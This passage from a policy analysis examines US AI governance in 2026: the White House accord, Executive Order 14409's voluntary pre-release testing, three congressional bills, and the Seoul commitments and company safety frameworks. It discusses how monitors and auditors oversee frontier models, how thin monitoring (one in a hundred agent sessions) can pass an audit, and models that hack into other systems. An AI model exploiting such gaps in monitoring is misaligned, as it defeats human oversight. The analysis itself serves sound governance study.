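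Nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch at the White House on 29 September, and six signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported, though both companies had joined Biden's commitments.

The accord fits on one page and has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

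- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
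- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. Most of the text describes what companies "should" do, but it ends with a firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

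The two texts differ most on future legislation. In 2023 officials wrote that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The accord's signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

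People in the room left with different ideas of what they had agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone signed for the same reason.

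#### Dates for December and January

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so their report is due at the start of February 2027.

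The task force has also taken on the job of getting the accord carried out. Its members met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) listed from the White House's statement. (SpaceX, which now includes xAI, attended for Elon Musk's side.)

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
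| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement on the 2023 promises. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is, whereas no one could have said when a company had failed to do enough red-teaming. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and the promise about the board committee is only a promise to try.

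The FTC chairman's place on the task force could matter more than the dates, because the FTC polices deception. A company that announced an auditor it had not hired would be deceiving the public, and the chairman is one of the officials following its progress. Trump may not have had this in mind, since Duball observed that the president's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI did not include the FTC.

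### What the auditor would check

The accord's signatories mainly delegate checking, one of the three kinds of delegation. They decide the content themselves, since they meet to set the common standards and each writes its own minimum standards for internal controls. They also choose the auditor.

This arrangement limits what an auditor can find. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets up a monitor that checks one in every hundred of its agents' sessions for attempts to break into other computers. An auditor could confirm that the monitor checks that share of sessions and raises an alarm when it should. The developer would pass, even if a competent outsider thought that one in a hundred was far too few. Cofone's complaint about AI laws applies here too, and Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness.

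The order of the dates makes this worse, because the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December but need not have minimum standards until a month later. An auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped design. Avani Desai warns against this in *Schellman CEO* (2026).

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and objects that nobody has defined who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent review of their work. Such rules would favour established firms like Schellman over small newcomers, so Desai has a clear commercial interest in them,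 but people with nothing to sell have made similar arguments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the problem was who would pay for evaluators' work.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows why these details matter, because the accord has no provision against it. The company had already pledged to let outside evaluators work inside it, and it named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture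 may still do a thorough job, and Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled.

Most people accept the audits of listed companies, even though the companies pay the auditors, because the accounting profession has long-standing rules on competence and independence. The accord creates a similar role without such rules.

### Whether auditing is too young for rules

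The best defence of the accord is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* argues that a regulation prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. The 2023 text likewise described safety testing as an open area of scientific inquiry.

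A law that required the best tests of 2023 would now make companies run tests designed for much weaker systems, which is a good reason not to write a specific testing method into law.

The state of the science does not explain the other omissions. Rules on conflicts of interest don't depend on how language models work, and a company can disclose what it pays an evaluator and which risks the evaluator did not examine without any scientific advance. The accord also includes no promise to publish even a summary of the auditor's reports, which go to a board committee.

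Barring everyone with a commercial tie from auditing seems likely to leave too few people able to do the work for now. The field consists mainly of small nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the developers. This is a reason to require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest rather than to prohibit such conflicts, but the accord does neither.

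Politics may explain the gaps better. Administration officials had long distrusted the leading evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to calculate how to do the most good and often favour slowing AI development. Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", Eastland reports. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described the attacks on evaluators over these ties 11 days before the signing. Trump's advisers would have had to settle this argument if the accord had named acceptable auditors or set qualifications for them, but it left "auditor" undefined, which let everyone sign.

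### The five tests on both texts

The 2023 commitments do badly on the first test, which is what the expert body can do. Outside experts could test models, but nobody could judge whether a company had kept its word. That is weak delegation, but it is also weak cover, because a government trying to look serious would normally give its experts a more prominent role. The accord gives its auditor a prominent role but lets the company control access, pay and publication, which is closer to what the cover explanation predicts. The test will be more informative once an auditor has reported something unwelcome. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors.

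Lack of knowledge explains only some of the vagueness in both texts. In 2023 nobody could say how much red-teaming was enough, but security specialists already knew how to restrict access to valuable files, and the promises could have included an outside inspection of those restrictions. Lack of knowledge also does not explain why the accord omits conflicts of interest.

The third test concerns revisions, and the 2023 text fits the design explanation poorly because its drafters hardly used the freedom to revise it that they gained by leaving it non-binding. Officials changed it once. The commitments about particular models at first covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that never caught up with the leaders would have had little to do. When the second group of companies joined, officials extended these commitments to any model more powerful than that company's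 own best. This made the text stricter, but it corrected a drafting problem and did not follow from a technical finding. Apple signed essentially the same list in July 2024, after another year of research on testing.

The accord looks better on this point. New evidence about the technology probably shaped its line about models that hack into other systems, since companies had already disclosed such incidents. But the approaching election could also explain that line. The accord also leaves out public reporting and the marking of AI-generated content, though no discovery had made either pointless.

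#### Why neither president got a binding version

The White House most likely relied on voluntary promises in 2023 because it lacked the authority to do more. Biden could not impose the whole list of commitments on private companies without Congress, and the White House said publicly that it would pursue legislation. Later that year it also issued an executive order on AI, which Wang and colleagues class as mandatory. Biden's officials thus kept seeking binding rules, as this explanation predicts. Trump's administration later rescinded the order but did not undo the companies' commitments.

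Lack of authority explains less in 2026, because Trump does not want a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a reason that fits the design explanation when he said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier congressional report. But the accord contains almost no technical detail that would become outdated if written into law. A statute could require companies to have controls, an internal team, an independent auditor and a board committee, and these requirements would be no harder to keep up to date than a financial audit requirement. Legislators have started to write such laws. California enacted laws in October that include a process for validating AI auditors, Illinois has legislated for safety audits, and a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act covers much of the same ground as the accord, according to Crowell & Moring.

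Some signatories don't seem to be the ones resisting. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act two weeks before the signing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. His model therefore combines expert rule-writing with legal force, a combination that the design explanation treats as impractical.

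The government appears to have been at least as reluctant about enforcement as the companies, some of which signed a text weaker than the one they had asked for. This differs from the usual version of the cover explanation, in which companies are the party avoiding enforcement.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, questions the companies' motives for supporting regulation. It argues that the signatories already had all four layers and would benefit if Congress made them compulsory, because smaller rivals would have to build them from nothing. If the layers were already in place, the companies would keep their promise in any form, and the accord's legal status would hardly matter. But the companies agreed to form teams and hire auditors by the end of December, which suggests that some of the work remained to be done. The point about smaller rivals is more plausible,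 and Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut small developers out.

The voluntary form also creates a legal risk, because competitors who meet to agree on standards may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's regular meetings may raise the same concern. Congress could remove much of that risk by assigning the standard-setting to a supervised body. A binding law might therefore make it easier for companies that want common standards to write them.

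#### Once the standards exist

The last test is whether authorities make finished standards binding. The federal government never did this with the 2023 promises, although the companies had agreed to keep them only until a law replaced them. US states have passed laws on some of the same subjects, including transparency about safety.

The accord reaches this point early in 2027, when the signatories' minimum standards and the task force's report are due. If the companies publish their standards, federal agencies could write them into contracts for AI systems without waiting for Congress, as they did with NIST's cybersecurity framework. If the standards stay private, outsiders will be unable to tell whether any of them are worth making compulsory. Trump has also mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but has not said who would sit on it or how it would work.

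## Voluntary government testing before release

The signatories of the White House accord choose their own auditors, but several developers also let federal scientists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models before public release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also wrote the cybersecurity framework.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later secretary could probably shrink it as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

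The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department then removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website and did not immediately explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

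These agreements delegate checking only in a weak sense. CAISI can find out what a model is capable of, but the developer can release the model regardless of the findings.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Such a model can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic first gave it to about 50 organisations rather than releasing it to the public, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

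On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process with these steps:

1. **Submission.** A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. **Testing.** Agencies measure the model's ability to attack computer systems, using a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on the benchmark.
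3. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.
4. **Access.** The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Early release.** The developer and the government together choose those partners, which use the model to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

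The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 April and to everyone on 1 June, the government's access could start on 2 March and would end when the banks received the model. The order sets no waiting period between the two releases.

The order also doesn't let the NSA extend the 30 days, require a safeguard or stop the release, even if the agency finds that a model can shut down a power grid. Section 3(c) rules out reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

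Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be a covered model. CAISI also tests for biological risks, but the order doesn't name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department, which houses it, only a consulting role.

Even so, this arrangement delegates much more than the promises either president obtained from the companies. Government experts write the test, set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. Abbott and colleagues observed that such strong delegation rarely accompanies a text without legal force. This arrangement combines the two only because the experts' decisions have no legal consequence for the developer.

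### How 90 days became 30

Administration officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned executive order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made compliance mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That account is second-hand and doesn't explain who removed the requirement or why.

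A later draft, from May, gave the government up to 90 days of access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump planned to sign the order that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

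David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, also lobbied against the draft. When the signed version cut the period to 30 days, Sacks called it "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks understood the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not to every new version. Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

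The 90-day draft was already largely voluntary, so a developer that found 90 days too long could have declined to take part. Industry executives objected anyway, presumably because they expected that refusing would be difficult. They may have feared the government's reaction, or the embarrassment of being the only large developer to keep its model from the NSA.

Either way, pressure from companies and their allies, not evidence about testing, made the text looser, as the cover explanation predicts. A technical case for the change would have needed to show that the NSA could evaluate a model properly in 30 days, and nobody seems to have argued that it could.

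### Why the order does not bind

#### Technical uncertainty

The design explanation has some support here. Nobody knows exactly how good at hacking a model must be before it deserves special treatment, and the answer will change as defences improve. The government also had too few people who could work it out. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS.

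But the order already allows for this uncertainty. It directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can replace an outdated test, and it leaves each designation to the NSA director. A mandatory order could have kept both provisions and added one sentence requiring developers to submit their most capable models, without locking in any technical details.

A shortage of experts is a better reason to delay a mandatory system than to reject one. An administration that lacked experts but wanted binding rules could have set a later starting date and begun hiring. Instead, section 3(c) rules out using the order to require approval and sets no date to revisit the question.

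#### The cost of delayed releases

Sacks preferred 30 days because of the cost of delay. For example, if a developer needs 30 days for its own final checks on a new model, the government can test the model during that time without delaying its release. A 90-day window would delay the release by 60 days, which would cost the developer $1.2 billion if the model would earn $20 million a day.

This is a good explanation for the shorter window, but it doesn't explain why the window is optional. A compulsory 30-day test wouldn't burden this developer either. The developer might worry that officials would miss their deadline, but a law can address that by allowing the release once the time is up. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials have asked for more information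 or gone to court.

A compulsory test might even reduce the disadvantage of delay, because a rival could no longer reach the American market first by skipping the test. It would do less to limit competition from Chinese developers that release models for anyone to download, and Trump's advisers worried about losing ground to China.

#### The president's powers

Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order alone. As an analysis in Just Security explains, the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one, and the order doesn't invoke any existing statute. Courts would quickly have blocked a licensing system that lacked this authority.

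The rest of the order fits this explanation well, because the government used its authority where it had it. Under Section 2, CISA must issue "Binding Operational Directives" to strengthen the defences of civilian federal agencies, which must obey them. The order gives developers a voluntary framework instead.

Still, the lack of a licensing power doesn't explain why the new order imposes no duties on developers at all. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. Lawyers disagreed about whether the act allowed this. Trump rescinded Biden's order on returning to office, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, finds that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one.

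Trump could also have made testing a condition of federal contracts for AI systems, as Liu proposes, but the order doesn't do this. Nor did he ask Congress for the power he lacked. In the order's opening section, he promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Limited authority therefore explains why the order has no licence requirement, but hostility to regulation is the simplest explanation for why the administration didn't use or seek other powers.

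Not all the companies shared this hostility. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects both real concern and self-interest, since large developers can more easily afford such tests, which might also make it harder for cheap Chinese models to enter the American market.

### Pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI

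On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable, but in practice the public lost access altogether. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

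OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government the models' capabilities and, "at their request", would begin the release with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The administration approved a broad release around 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

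OpenAI's statements establish that the government made a request and that the company changed its plans, but not that the government made a threat. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. This is likely, because what had just happened to Anthropic would have put pressure on OpenAI even without an explicit threat.

#### Whether this amounts to licensing

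Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps together work like a licensing system. The government sets the standard, helps decide who gets a model early and influences when everyone else gets it. Companies that refuse can expect trouble. The centre is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

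Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of section 3(c), which is fair politically but not legally. The clause prevents anyone from reading section 3 as the source of a licensing power. It doesn't stop the government from using its other powers, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict exports of a model without breaching the order.

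The evidence for a standing licensing system is also limited. Both episodes took place in June and early July, before the agencies had finished the framework, so neither shows how the framework works. A licensing system makes it unlawful to release a product without permission, whereas OpenAI's delay shows only that one company yielded to one request. To show that the practice has become general, one would need to know whether developers have waited for approval of later models, and what happened to any that didn't.

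Even with these reservations, the two episodes count against the cover explanation, because the voluntary label may have made a strong arrangement look weaker than it was. Anthropic's models were unavailable for almost three weeks, a heavier penalty than anything in the 2023 commitments or the 2026 accord.

They also suggest a reason for choosing a non-binding instrument that theories based on agreements between equals tend to miss. A licensing statute would bind the government as well as the companies. It would probably set criteria and deadlines, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. An informal request has no criteria or deadline, and a company that complies has no decision to appeal. Officials who want to keep their discretion may therefore prefer an arrangement without legal force, even if they intend companies to obey.

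Observers with different politics worried about this discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners, an omission unrelated to the difficulty of testing AI.

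Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the order because it avoided mandatory licensing, but warned that the administration must not use it to punish companies. Formal licensing would let officials stop releases permanently, and courts often defer to the government on national security. A statute might protect developers better, depending on how narrowly Congress wrote it.

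Anthropic seems to have concluded that a narrow law would be an improvement. In October it confirmed that it was showing lawmakers a draft bill. The government could block a model under the bill only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and that no other department could suspend the model. The bill would require Anthropic to undergo outside evaluation, but it would make a repeat of what happened in June much harder.

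### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. An official would not describe the framework's contents but confirmed that the administration was talking to many more companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

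The next day officials went through the framework with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would see the details. Developers outside the meetings could not learn the government's terms for handling their models, and allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published set of hacking problems might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The framework instead covers matters such as confidentiality, protection against insiders and the handling of intellectual property. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to share a document with everyone merely because it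 was unclassified.

CAISI's results may also be secret. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to the financial news site Value The Markets (*Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*). If this is right, outsiders can no longer see what one of the government's main testing bodies finds or whether developers respond.

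That makes the most useful test of an expert body very hard to apply. A developer might fix a serious flaw because the NSA found it, or might ignore the NSA and release the model, and the public could not tell which had happened. Nolan complained in August that the rulebook was private, and the same complaint applies to the results.

A secret standard is also hard to turn into a public one. State legislatures could write NIST's cybersecurity framework into their safe-harbour laws because anyone could read it. States can't do that with a document they haven't seen, and courts can't use it to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

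The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In late November, the legal guide *United States* (Tam) still described the federal approach as largely voluntary. There was no sign of publication by early December.

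Companies and the government are cooperating to some extent. At a meeting on 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force and the accord's signatories discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently discovered in cryptography. Both sides repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies have an obvious interest in warning the government about such a discovery, so their cooperation here is weak evidence of what they would do with a finding that could delay a profitable model.

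### Three proposals in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
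|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who evaluates models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| **What developers would face** | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | No release of an advanced model without approval | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
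| **Status in early December** | Introduced in July; revised outline published in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The draft was closer to existing practice than the Act. It would have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, mainly to write voluntary standards and evaluate models. It would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models.

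In July the two introduced a stronger bill. It would create a new under secretary of commerce to license the verification organisations and write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The under secretary would have to consult the public before making rules. Trahan's November revision would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but no bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

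Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes the revised bill as setting federal safety standards, whereas Hashim and colleagues find no binding ones. Both may be right if the revised bill keeps the approach taken in July, because a regulator can require every developer to have a framework covering certain risks without deciding how safe a model has to be. Each developer would then choose its own limits, much as companies in Responsible Care chose their own emission targets.

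The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is closest to what critics think the administration already does. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as formalising the current approach. Formalising it would be a large change, because developers would know in advance that they needed approval and from whom.

The SAFE AI Act makes the most use of government experts. Their evaluations would begin before a developer used a model internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. CAISI could require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

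All three proposals undermine the claim that experts can write the rules only if the text is non-binding. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, Congress would make safety standards mandatory and leave government experts to write them.

Speed remains the best argument for the voluntary approach. Trump's agencies had 60 days to produce a framework and finished on time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of three sets of rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and Mythos did not exist 18 months before Trump's order. However, the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so the government could act on an obvious danger before the standards were finished.

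A government that gives experts a role in a bill must also hire them, and evaluators who can test a frontier model can earn far more at the companies they would be evaluating. If a government made testing compulsory without enough evaluators, it might approve models it hadn't properly examined or delay harmless ones. This shortage is a problem for all three proposals, but the voluntary framework depends on the same people.

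The proposals have better prospects than they did before the midterm elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). However, Trump could veto a bill, and he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the override, it would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

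## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that the FRONTIER Act would regulate are published policies in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Companies began writing them before any law required it. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish one.

### The promise in Seoul

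Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The UK government said it was a world first for an agreement to span so many regions.

The text repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item, but its main demand was new. According to an archived copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, in which it would:

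- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Neither the 2023 promises nor the 2026 accord contains anything so demanding.

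How much this promise restricts a company depends on the thresholds it sets for itself. Suppose one company's threshold is a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen, and another's is a model that can design a new one. The second company may release models that the first must hold back, and both would still keep the promise. Companies should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds they choose.

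The governments delegated the content of the rule to the companies it was meant to restrain. They also let each company amend that content if it published its reasons, citing the "evolving state of the science". Although a developer probably knows more about its own models than anyone else, it also bears the cost of every strict threshold it sets. Uncertain science doesn't explain why no outside body got a say, since Britain already had an AI Safety Institute that could at least have proposed thresholds.

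*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, compares the resulting policies of 12 companies. Ten of these companies were among the original 16 signatories, so about a third of that group had apparently not published a framework that METR counted. All 12 policies explained how the company would update the text, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The other four companies, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, had all signed the promise in Seoul, though their policies may have set conditions for withholding a release instead. METR recorded only whether a policy contained each element, so vague and precise halting conditions counted the same.

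### Thresholds and tests

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have adopted similar ones since. The basic rule is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026 and Google DeepMind in April 2026. OpenAI's current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

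For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model has "High" capability if it gives beginners meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

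OpenAI begins with automated tests whose scores suggest whether a model has reached a given capability level. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert slightly below each main threshold, so that a model is less likely to cross one unnoticed between assessments. At both companies, test scores alone don't settle the decision, because staff also weigh other evidence.

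Anthropic has gone further and largely abandoned fixed tests and lists of safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months assessing whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters that block dangerous requests. It also recommends that every developer secure such a model against well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to do that alone.

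The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ a good deal between companies. One of Anthropic's measures is a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. In its worked example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so overall progress is a factor of

$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical level is instead reached when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. If progress tripled in pace, Anthropic's models would probably reach their company's threshold and OpenAI's would not. Both companies also ask whether AI can do the work of their human researchers. Google DeepMind gives no number and refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical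 rates".

Perhaps nobody knows which of these is right. But an outside body required to choose would at least pick one, whereas now the same event could trigger strict safeguards at one company and not at another.

### Who decides, and who can change the text

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice. Leadership can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI's experts therefore have access to the evidence but do not control the decision.

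Anthropic gives a formal role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose some of the company's directors. Google DeepMind assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who approve a release also depend on its commercial success.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
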